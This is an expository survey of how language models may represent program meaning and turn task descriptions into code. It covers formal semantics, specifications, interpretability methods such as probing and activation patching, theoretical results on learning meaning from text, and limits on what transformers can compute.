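# How language models represent the meaning of code and turn descriptions into programs

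## Program meaning, specifications and the tools for reading a model

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is source code, and the models can turn a task described in ordinary English into a program that does it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes coding agents that now produce whole features and systems from short prompts, running tests and fixing errors as they go.

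No accepted theory explains what language models represent about the meaning of a program, that is, about what happens when it runs, or how they turn a description of a task into the structure of a program that carries it out. Understanding these problems requires some vocabulary from the theory of programming languages and some idea of how researchers look inside a trained network.

### One small program

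Take the task "return the largest number in a list". A Python programmer might write:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The variable `best` holds the largest number found so far. The loop compares each number in the list with `best` and updates `best` whenever the number is larger.

In a file, this program is a string of characters. A parser converts the string into an abstract syntax tree, which keeps the program's nested structure but not its spelling and layout. The top of the tree is a function definition with one parameter, `numbers`, and a body of three statements in order. The first statement, an assignment, has two branches: the variable `best` and an expression that looks up position 0 of `numbers`. The loop has three branches: its variable `n`, the list, and a body containing a single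 conditional. The conditional's branches are the comparison `n > best` and a second assignment. The return statement has only the variable `best` beneath it. The tree doesn't contain the colons, spaces and line breaks, but they help determine its shape. If someone indents the last line by four more spaces, the return statement moves inside the loop, and the function returns 3 for the list [3, 7, 5] because it stops after the first number. In his 1981 lecture notes, *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, Plotkin attaches meaning to trees and never directly to strings.

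A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what each construct of a language does when it runs. In the small-step kind, a configuration ⟨c, σ⟩ pairs the code still to run, c, with the program state σ, the values of all variables at that moment. Rules fix which configuration can follow which. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, write out such rules for a toy language with assignment and addition. An assignment first reduces its right-hand side to a value, one step at a time, and then stores the value. If `n` is 7, the innermost line of the function runs like this:

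⟨best = n, σ⟩ → ⟨best = 7, σ⟩ → ⟨ε, σ[best ↦ 7]⟩

Here ε means that nothing is left to run, and σ[best ↦ 7] is the old state with `best` changed to 7. Addition has one rule for reducing the left operand, one for reducing the right, and one for replacing two numbers with their sum. A program's text and the language's rules together determine its meaning. If a language defined + as subtraction, 2 + 2 would evaluate to 0.

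Applied over and over, the rules produce a trace, the sequence of program states that the program passes through on a given input. How much happens in one step is up to whoever writes the semantics. If every statement, every test and every turn of the loop counts as a step, the trace on [3, 7, 5] looks like this, with `numbers` the same throughout:

| Step | What runs | n | best |
|---|---|---|---|
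| 1 | best = numbers[0] | – | 3 |
| 2 | loop takes 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 > 3 is false | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | loop takes 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 > 3 is true | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | best = n | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | loop takes 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 > 7 is false | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | loop finds no more numbers | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | return best (7) | 5 | 7 |

Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a small model on programs that move a robot around a grid. Their paper, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, defines the meaning of a program as the collection of all its traces. A coarser definition considers only inputs and outputs. Under that definition, the function above means the same as one that sorts the list and returns the last item, though their intermediate states have little in common. Plotkin allows for both, noting that one system often admits several definitions of behaviour. Anyone who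 claims that a model represents what a program means therefore has to specify which definition they are using, because a model could give the right answer, 7, with nothing inside it that corresponds to step 5.

Complete traces are hard to get even from ordinary software tools. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that no program can compute all possible executions of an arbitrary program, so analysts use approximations. Abstract interpretation runs the program on coarser values, such as the signs of numbers. The list [3, 7, 5] then becomes [+, +, +], and `best` starts as +. The test `n > best` has no definite answer, since one positive number may or may not exceed another, so the analysis follows both branches, and `best` is + at the end of either. This shows that the function returns a positive number for every list of three positive numbers. On [−, +], the test does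 have a definite answer at the second turn of the loop, because any positive number exceeds any negative one, and the result is again +.

The signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product, but not always the sign of their sum. A positive plus a negative can be positive or negative, and *Abstraction in abstract interpretation* (Cousot, 1999) marks that case as inconclusive. A sound abstraction covers every real execution and may also cover some that can never happen. An analysis without information about the list's length will therefore warn that `numbers[0]` may fail, even in a program that never passes in an empty list. Testing, by contrast, covers only some executions and can miss the one that fails. Abstractions are useful for research on language models because they let a researcher who finds only the sign of `best` inside a model, and not its value, define exactly which part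 of the semantics the model represents.

### What a specification leaves open

A specification is any statement of what a program should do, such as "return the largest number in a list". Many programs satisfy this one. One loops through the list, another sorts it and takes the last item, and a third calls Python's built-in `max`, and their syntax trees are very different. The specification also doesn't say what to do with an empty list, which has no largest number. The function above stops with an error in that case. Another programmer might return 0 or Python's "no value" marker `None`, and neither would contradict the specification. A single function can also satisfy differently worded specifications, such as "find the top score" and "give me the maximum of these values". Because the mapping between specifications and programs is many-to-many, a model that turns one into the other has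 no unique right answer.

A description can leave a task's ordinary behavior unclear, as well as its edge cases. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which removes every number that appears more than once.

Prose is the least precise kind of specification. An input-output example such as [3, 7, 5] → 7 is exact, but only for one input. A test states an expectation as runnable code, such as `assert largest([3, 7, 5]) == 7`. A programmer can collect hundreds of tests, but only a finite number. If the first line of the function's body were changed to `best = 0`, this test would still pass. The mistake would only show up with a list like [−4, −2], for which the altered function returns 0 instead of −2.

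A logical condition can cover all inputs at once. For a result r it might read:

r ∈ numbers, and x ≤ r for every x ∈ numbers

Without the first half, 100 would be an acceptable answer for [3, 7, 5]; without the second, 3 would be. Programmers can check a condition like this at run time, whenever the function returns, or hand it to a verifier, software that tries to prove it for every possible input. On an empty list no r meets the condition, so its author must either exclude that input or add a clause for it. If the user wanted `None` there, the condition as it stands is too strong, because it rules out intended behaviour. With one of its halves missing it would be too weak. (The technical terms are a trap. Lahiri calls a specification sound if no correct program fails it and complete if incorrect programs do fail it; *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*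 (2026) uses the two words the other way round.)

Whether a condition is too strong or too weak depends on what the user meant, which no tool can look up. A prose description has no formal semantics to compare the condition with, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out, so the user has to read the formal version and approve it. For the same reason, experiments that measure how faithfully a model turns prose into code must use tests, or some other formal stand-in, in place of the user's intention.

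### Reading and changing hidden states

The networks behind today's language models are mostly transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ does this:

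h′ = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + Attention(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>)
h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then mixes in content from those with high weights. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then transforms each position separately. The vector at each position after each layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. After `if n >`, for example, it should give `best` a high score. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The design has no dedicated place for a variable's value or a syntax tree, so if a model tracks either while it writes, it does so in the hidden states.

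A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from hidden states. To look for the value of `best`, a researcher would run a model over the text of many programs, save the hidden state at a chosen token in each, and execute the programs to get the true values. The researcher would then train the probe on part of this data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Most probes are linear, computing softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state and the matrix W and vector b are learned. High accuracy shows that the value can be predicted from the hidden state, but not how much of the computation the probe did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warn that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could find the value of `best` by running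 `largest` itself, even if the hidden state held only the function's text and input.

Their remedy is a control task, which uses the same probe and hidden states but random labels. In the original version, each word keeps one randomly chosen label, so the probe can do well only by memorising. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. Suppose a probe is right about `best` 95 per cent of the time and scores 90 per cent on the control. Its own capacity could account for most of that success. If it scored 40 per cent on the control, that explanation would be much weaker. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this control is not a fair match for the real task, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control. Controls can also be designed around a shortcut that the probe might take.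 In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the position of a hidden state already helps to predict the label, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For code, the shortcut might be a variable's name or the number of lines so far. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear map cannot reach.

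The logit lens needs no training. A model produces its token scores by multiplying the final hidden state by a matrix, W<sub>U</sub>. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Applying it after every layer at `if n >` would show the layer at which `best` becomes the top-scoring token. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, which they may not, so a variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Both lenses score only single tokens, so they cannot directly show an idea like "this loop finds a maximum", which has no token of its own.

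With a probe, the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They respond to a practical difficulty: single neurons tend to react to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time explains little. An SAE encodes a hidden state h as a much longer vector z, decodes z into an approximation ĥ, and learns to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of z towards zero. The result describes each hidden state by a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers then label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most; one feature might respond to the first line of a loop, say. Such a label is a hypothesis. The reconstruction also loses some of the signal, and Barez and colleagues list further faults, among them general features that stay inactive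 because a more specific feature has absorbed them.

In activation patching, researchers change part of a model's computation and observe the effect on its output. For example, a researcher gives a model the function `largest` and asks for its result on [3, 7, 5], then on [3, 9, 5]. The researcher then repeats the first run, replacing one hidden state with the corresponding one from the second run, and lets the later layers finish. If the answer changes from 7 to 9, that hidden state carried information about the list that the model uses. Researchers often measure the change in the right answer's score and repeat the swap across layers and positions to trace where the information is carried. Replacing a whole vector transfers everything in it, so a more precise version replaces only the component along a direction found with a probe. If nothing changes, the result is hard to interpret because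 the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Steering adds a vector v to the hidden states while the model is writing, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average hidden state over one set of texts, such as functions that call `max`, from the average over another, such as functions with an explicit loop. If adding v makes a model write loops where it would otherwise have called `max`, the direction influences that choice. It may also influence much else, so successful steering is evidence of an effect but doesn't establish the mechanism.

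These methods support claims of two different strengths. Information is recoverable if a probe can extract it from a hidden state, whether or not the model uses it. It is causally used if altering it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe alone that "the model uses P". Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Brewing into Resolution*. A probe replaces all the layers above the hidden state with its own readout, so its success does not show whether those layers could read the same vector. They measure separately whether an outside classifier can extract an answer and whether the model's own remaining layers can decode it.

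Suppose a linear probe uses a direction w in the hidden state h to detect whether the result of `largest` is above 5. To test whether the model uses this information, a researcher can erase that direction by replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, then let the model finish its answer. If the model now gets the result wrong but its other outputs don't change, it was using the information the probe found.

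## Whether program meaning can be learned from text alone

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that training on text alone can't teach a model anything about what happens when a program runs. Probing a model for the value of `best` would be pointless if this were true. The paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside the language. For English, this is what a speaker is trying to communicate, while for Java the paper uses the input-output definition, in which a program means the function it computes.

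### The learner who only reads Java

In one thought experiment, a language model of any type trains for any length of time on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. It gets only the source code, with no compiler, compiled code, or sample inputs or outputs. Someone then gives it a program and asks for the output.

Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous, and they chose it for that reason. The learner could discover that `+` and `-` both stand between two numbers or names, but nothing in the files shows what result either gives for 2 and 2. Reading more code wouldn't help, because it would only show more of where the operators appear and not what they do.

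Bender and Koller raise the objection to their own argument that GitHub is full of unit tests, the Java counterparts of `assert largest([3, 7, 5]) == 7`. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. They add that its developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, and that such a learner has partial grounding, meaning some link from the language to what lies outside it.

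Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, answers that a model doesn't need to be told which parts of the code are tests. After `assertEquals(f(x),` the next thing in the file is nearly always the value of f on x, so evaluating the function becomes a subproblem of predicting the next token. Code also contains less direct clues. For example, array indices almost always fall within the array's bounds, which constrains the arithmetic that could have produced them.

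Comments are a weaker source of information about meaning. A comment such as "Returns the largest number" describes a function in English, but Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what English means either. A comment with a worked example is more useful because, like a test, it gives an input and the expected output.

Michael's reply seems right, but it establishes only that text contains some signal about execution, not that the signal is enough to learn what programs mean. Michael also notes that the signal could mislead, because programmers don't choose their tests at random, and a learner that never runs code may be unable to separate their habits from the actual rules of Java.

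### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the dispute into mathematics. They give the learner something much better than a corpus: an assertion oracle, which answers whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. A context κ is the text before and after an expression. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of e in κ, with the special value ∅ if e isn't a valid expression there. Then the oracle computes

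ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle answers every question correctly, whereas real code contains only the assertions that programmers happened to write, a few of which are wrong. A learner that can't learn meaning from the oracle therefore can't learn it from assertions in a corpus either. Success with the oracle is weaker evidence that a learner could succeed with a corpus, because that inference assumes that enough text would amount to oracle access.

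Learning the meaning, in this framework, means emulating it with two machines. One, μ, may consult the oracle and converts each expression into a representation. The other, δ, may not. It receives two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions are equal there. The pair emulates a class of languages if, for every language L in the class, every context κ, and all expressions e and e′ that are valid in κ,

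⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ<sub>L</sub>(e), μ<sub>L</sub>(e′) | κ) answers yes.

The same two machines have to work for every language in the class, since the learner isn't told in advance which one it is learning. In a language model, the hidden state would correspond to μ's output, and δ would be something like a probe.

The positive theorem requires strong transparency, which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Merrill and colleagues prove that the class of all strongly transparent languages can be emulated, and their μ is a few lines of Python. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and returns the position of the first one that is equal to the expression according to the oracle.

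Suppose a language has only digits and `+`, and its expressions are ordered with the digits first. To represent `2+2`, μ compares it with the empty string, then with `0`, `1`, `2`, `3` and `4`, and stops at `4`, which has the same value. Counting from zero, that is position 5. The search stops at the same position for `1+3` and at position 6 for `2+3`, so δ only has to check whether two positions match. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. Values never depend on context, so an answer about `2+2` alone also holds for the `2+2` in `2+2+4`.

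This learner can now do sums without having been told what `+` does, because the string where it stops is the answer in ordinary decimal notation. It is extremely slow, since the number of questions it asks grows roughly elevenfold with each extra digit in the answer. The theorem sets no limit on the number of questions.

Adding variables, so that `x = 2; x + 6` is a program, breaks strong transparency because the value of `x` is 2 here but could be 5 in another program. With no text around them, `x` and `y` both have the value ∅, as does the empty string. The oracle therefore counts all three as equal, μ gives both variables position 0, and δ wrongly treats `x` and `y` as equal everywhere, even after `x = 2; y = 3`. Almost all real code has this problem. Even a local variable violates the condition, so the theorem does not cover `largest`, whose variable `best` changes value.

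A cleverer μ might still cope, because δ can see the context. If the language is known in advance, it certainly can: δ just needs a built-in interpreter. To prove that emulation can fail, Merrill and colleagues use a family of languages that the learner can't tell apart. Each contains programs of this form, for every whole number n:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each language also contains the same programs with `print(True)` as the last line. Everything follows the rules of Python except `M`, whose fixed value m differs between languages and may be infinite. Emulating the language requires knowing when `leq()` equals `True`, which is whenever n is less than m.

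Suppose m is infinite, so the oracle always answers "equal". The learner must stop asking at some point; say the largest n it has tried is 1,000. In the language where m is 1,001, it would have received the same answers and built the same representations. But at n = 1,001, `leq()` is false in that language and true in the infinite one. Since δ receives identical information in both cases, it gets one of them wrong, and asking more questions only moves the failure to a larger n.

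Both theorems are about program meaning in the strict sense, but it is easy to read too much into the negative one. Variable binding removes the guarantee that meaning can be learned, but learning becomes impossible only when binding is combined with a hidden fact that has infinitely many possible values. If no program used an n above a million, a learner could find out all it needs about m with twenty questions, by repeatedly halving the range. Most constants in real programs are also defined somewhere in the text. A closer match to `M` would be the largest value of a Java `int`, 2,147,483,647. A learner could miss it if no test went near it, but this would hardly matter for most programs. Merrill and colleagues count any such miss as a failure because their definition allows no errors. The definition also covers only closed programs, which take no user input, and they leave a probabilistic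 version as an open question.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained models on artificial languages and found that they learned to reproduce semantic relations between expressions when the language was strongly transparent. The models got worse at this when the researchers made the expressions' values depend on context and changed nothing else. This decline is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is much weaker than an impossibility. Later experiments on small models trained on programs have also found information about execution in their hidden states.

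Besides assertions, the sentences writers leave out can reveal meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a perfect model of a text distribution contains enough information to tell whether one sentence entails another, provided the writers follow certain principles of good communication. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) spells out the assumption that writers try to be informative and brief. They therefore seldom add a sentence that already follows from the last one, so a sentence's absence is a clue that it was entailed. Programmers similarly have little reason to test whether `x > 3` inside `if x > 5:`. But the proof is about English sentences, and careful programmers sometimes repeat checks on purpose.

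### What minimising the training loss guarantees

None of these proofs deals with how a network learns. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) starts from the training objective, which is to minimise next-token loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. The paper examines whether a model with low next-token loss also produces good longer stretches of text.

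Their standard is a distinguisher, a program that reads the start of a document and the k tokens after it, and outputs 1 if it finds something wrong with those k tokens. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the documents. The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer, which read text one token at a time and update an internal memory. It guarantees that minimising the loss yields a network against which no distinguisher of size up to ℓ, within a set running time, has an advantage above ε. The size of the network is at most on the order of

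k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴

and doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

The proof uses any successful distinguisher to build a better model. If a distinguisher has advantage α, the proof attaches it to the network, multiplies the probability of every continuation it flags by e<sup>−α</sup>, and rescales. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k and needs only a moderately larger network. So if moving up to the next size fails to cut the loss by ε²/4k, no distinguisher with an advantage above ε can exist. The loss starts at no more than log |Σ|, where |Σ| is the number of possible tokens, and can't fall below zero, so at most 4k log |Σ|/ε² sizes can be followed by such a cut. Choosing a size at random from a list ten times that long therefore works with probability 0.9, even if we don't know what the distinguishers detect.

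This theorem is about the distribution of text, so it has consequences for program meaning only where a mistake about meaning would show up in the text and a small network could catch it. Cao and Vempala give the example of a corpus of calculations that a small network can check, where the trained model must produce correct steps about as reliably as the corpus does. Unit tests seem similar. If a small recurrent network can run the function under test, it can flag a wrong expected value.

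The averaging weakens this considerably. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the expected value in an assertion. A model that got every one of them wrong would give a checker of those tokens an advantage of at most 0.0001, so a guarantee with ε = 0.01 would allow such a model. Lowering ε to 0.0001 multiplies the bound on the network's size by a hundred million. The guarantee also covers only how closely the model matches the corpus, including its bugs, and implies nothing about whether the model's hidden states track any program's variables.

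The theorem also makes the strong assumption that training finds the true minimum of the loss at each size, which practical training doesn't guarantee. Cao and Vempala leave open how much data that would take. The running time of the resulting network can grow exponentially with k. They suspect this is unavoidable for some texts, such as a corpus of large numbers followed by their prime factors, because a factorisation is easy to check but is commonly assumed to be intractable to find. A test file for a factoring function would pose the same problem.

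### Why code is unusually learnable

In *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), Zhao argues that machine learning has done so well on code because of the information code gives a learner. A parser can determine whether a file is syntactically valid, so every valid program is precise evidence about the rules. Errors are local, as when a type error points to one line. Programs are also compositional. A sorting function, for example, does the same thing inside a web server as inside a data pipeline. Zhao adds that this holds only if the function has no side effects or shared state, which is a relaxed version of the condition that Merrill and colleagues needed.

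Zhao ranks learning problems on a scale from 0, where no observation can separate the competing hypotheses, to 4, where a machine can check every output immediately. Training on existing programs belongs at level 3, because the learner sees valid examples but no invalid ones. Compilers and test suites add level 4 feedback when developers use them to filter training data or to reward a model for code that passes. A model that gets such rewards is no longer learning from text alone, so Bender and Koller's argument does not cover it. They expressly allow that grounding data can teach meaning.

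The mathematics behind the scale comes from the theory of learning in the limit, in which a learner receives the strings of an unknown infinite language one by one. The learner identifies the language if it eventually settles on the correct one, which is impossible for many classes of languages from valid examples alone. It generates from the language if, after some point, everything it writes is both new and valid, which is possible for strictly more classes. By analogy, a code model can keep writing valid Python without ever learning exactly which strings are valid Python.

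This helps explain how models write fluent code, but here a string is valid if it belongs to a given set, regardless of what it does when run. Even if the language consisted of all true assertions, a generator could succeed by writing `assert 1 == 1`, `assert 2 == 2` and so on forever. The test in the Java thought experiment is harder because someone else picks the program. Zhao doesn't claim that code models fully understand programming languages, and notes that they can't reliably decide whether an arbitrary program is valid.

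### A limit for human language, and whether it reaches code

The sceptical side gained a new theorem in August 2026. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how often any system could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which includes the situation and the earlier conversation. The uncertainty about M that remains once U is known, measured as entropy, has two parts:

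H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is ambiguity that would remain even with the context, and I(M; C | U) is what only the context can resolve. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of picking the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The bound holds for any representation of the utterance, including the hidden states of a perfect model with unlimited data. Cheng and Cotterell tried it on Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out pronouns that the situation makes obvious. Using about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, they calculated a ceiling of roughly 93 per cent for guessing the intended pronoun from the line alone. Classifiers reading the hidden states of six models stayed below it, and did little better than the 85 per cent that comes from copying the pronoun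 when there is one and otherwise guessing "I".

For finished programs, the limit mostly disappears. If M is what a program does, and the program takes no outside input, then its text and the language's rules determine M completely, so H(M | U) is zero and the bound excludes nothing. Context still matters when the text leaves something out, such as the language version. For example, `print(3 / 2)` prints 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3. The absence of a limit also doesn't answer Bender and Koller. It shows that some procedure, namely an interpreter, maps programs to their behaviour, but they doubted whether a learner could find that procedure by reading.

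The theorem does apply to the descriptions people write when they ask for code. For example, "return the largest number in a list" doesn't specify what should happen when the list is empty. Suppose a third of the people who write this want an error, a third want 0 and a third want `None`. The sentence is the same in each case, so H(M | U) is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and the bound gives p ≤ 1/3. No amount of training on text can raise the chance of guessing correctly above one third. A coding agent may do better if it can get more information by reading the rest of the project or asking the user.

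## What a transformer can compute about a program, and how hard synthesis is

A model that had learned all the rules of Python from text would still have only a fixed number of layers in which to apply them to a program. Those layers are enough for much of what a compiler does, but probably not for following every program's execution, unless the model can write down intermediate steps.

### Parsing, names and types

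Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably*, designed a small language called Mini-Husky, which resembles C and Rust. It has functions, user-defined types and nested blocks in curly braces. Every value has a type, such as `Int`, `Float` or `Bool`, and the language has no automatic conversion between types.

They study three tasks that a compiler performs before it produces machine code. One is building the abstract syntax tree. Another, symbol resolution, finds the definition that each use of a name refers to, which takes care when an inner block reuses a name:

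```
let a = 1;
{
    let a = 2;
    let x = a;
}
let y = a;
```

Here `x` is 2 and `y` is 1. The remaining task, type analysis, is to infer the types the programmer didn't state and report mismatches, such as passing 2.1 to a function that takes an `Int`.

Zhai and colleagues prove that a single transformer can build the syntax tree of every program that has L tokens and a tree less than D levels deep. The transformer needs a constant number of attention heads, and its width (the length of its hidden states) and number of layers are both O(log L + D), meaning at most proportional to log L + D. The same bound holds for symbol resolution. For type analysis it becomes O(log L + D + H), where H is the number of rounds that type inference needs. Each layer contains matrices whose size is the square of the width, so the total number of weights grows roughly as the cube of these expressions. If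 D is 10, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises log₂ L + D from about 20 to 30, which increases the number of weights by a factor of about 3.4.

In the proof, feed-forward layers perform logical operations such as AND and NOT, while attention fetches facts from other tokens, such as the nearest one to the left with a given property. To parse `n > best`, attention can fetch the finished expression on each side of the `>`, and a feed-forward layer can combine them into a comparison.

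The tree grows from the bottom up. For `largest`, this takes five rounds: the names and numbers, then small pieces such as `n > best`, then the conditional, then the loop, and finally the whole function. All pieces at the same height form in the same round, so a file with a thousand such functions needs hardly more rounds than one function.

The transformer resolves symbols from the top down. Over O(D) layers, it gives each definition and use of a name a short list of the blocks that enclose it. One more attention layer then matches each use to the right definition. Type inference can need more layers because of chains like `let b = a; let c = b;`, where the type of `c` can't be inferred until the type of `b` is known.

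This construction would be unreadable if written out as matrices, so Zhai and colleagues wrote it in Cybertron, a programming language they made for the purpose. They proved that transformer layers can carry out each of Cybertron's basic operations.

The result is useful only if D and H are small. Zhai and colleagues argue that they usually are, because programmers avoid deep nesting and long function bodies to keep code readable. That seems right for most handwritten code, though many parsers turn a sum of 500 terms, which is easy to read, into a tree about 500 levels deep. Unlike the models that write code, the transformers in the theorem are also encoders, in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and they use hard attention, which puts all its weight on the best-matching positions.

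Recurrent networks do much worse at type analysis, because they must carry everything they will need later in a fixed amount of memory. Suppose a file declares k functions, each taking one `Int`, `Float` or `Bool`, and then calls one of them. There are 3<sup>k</sup> possible sets of declarations. If two different sets leave the network's memory in the same state, some call is correct under one and wrong under the other, but the network will give the same answer in both cases. It therefore needs at least k log₂ 3 bits of memory to tell all the sets apart. Zhai and colleagues prove that a recurrent network's memory must grow in proportion to L even if D and H stay constant. A transformer can look up the declaration directly from the call because it keeps a hidden state for every token. Its working memory therefore also grows with the file, but its number of weights barely does.

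### Running a loop

Executing a program can be harder than compiling it because each step may depend on the result of the last. But not every loop has to be computed step by step. The loop in `largest` runs once for each number, but a single attention head could find the answer by giving larger numbers higher scores. A model that did this would match the function's input-output behaviour without going through its trace.

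Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for this loop, which swaps two variables at each `s` and rotates all five otherwise:

```
a, b, c, d, e = range(5)
for move in moves:
    if move == "s":
        a, b = b, a
    else:
        a, b, c, d, e = b, c, d, e, a
print(a)
```

If `moves` is `"srrs"`, the trace is:

| Move | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
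| r | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| r | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| s | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The program prints 3. With the same moves in the order `"rssr"`, it prints 2, so counting the swaps and rotations is not enough to predict the output. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses a similar five-variable program to show that predicting the next token of code can require state tracking. Recurrent networks suit this task well because five values fit in a fixed memory and each move needs one update.

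*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits with fixed depth, a number of gates polynomial in the input length, and gates that can take majority votes. In the class NC¹, the circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed number of layers is enough to predict what the loop prints for `moves` of every length.

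Logarithmic depth is enough because rearrangements combine in pairs. The first two moves combine into one rearrangement, the next two into another, and those two results can then be combined, so a thousand moves take about ten rounds. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers can do such tasks without writing out intermediate steps if they reuse a block of layers a logarithmic number of times. The limit may therefore be mild in practice, since an 80-layer model would have room for a million moves if each round took four layers. But no one knows how to combine steps in pairs like this for a long series of assignments such as `x9 = x4 and not x7`, where each uses earlier results.

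No one has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, though *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls this a widely believed conjecture. A proof for circuits in general would have to show that, at every fixed depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits fail at some NC¹ task. As of November 2026, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes proving bounds of this kind as a major open problem even at depth two.

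A stricter limit on precision removes the need for a conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* proves that a model whose numbers all have a constant number of bits stays within AC⁰, whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that these circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Such a model therefore can't predict the outcome of a loop that reads a long string and swaps two variables at every 1.

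A transformer can get around the limit by writing down the state. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) constructs a transformer that reads n symbols and then writes n more tokens, one for each state the simulated machine passes through. To write the next state, it looks up the previous state and the next input symbol and applies the machine's rule. For the loop above, it would write 10234, 02341, 23410 and 32410, and then the answer, 3. The same few layers run again for every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the amount of text it writes.

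How much this helps depends on how much the model may write. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that c log₂ n intermediate tokens aren't enough to leave TC⁰. With |Σ| possible tokens, the number of different texts of that length is

|Σ|<sup>c log₂ n</sup> = n<sup>c log₂ |Σ|</sup>

which is polynomial in n. A circuit can check them all side by side, at the cost of two more layers of gates. With T steps, by contrast, a transformer can solve anything that a circuit with T gates can, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* shows. Polynomially many steps therefore cover every problem solvable in polynomial time, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that with no bound on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

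### Checking a program against its specification

Program synthesis is the task of finding a program that meets a given specification. One method is to propose a program and check it, but if the specification covers every input, no algorithm can do the checking in all cases. This follows from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

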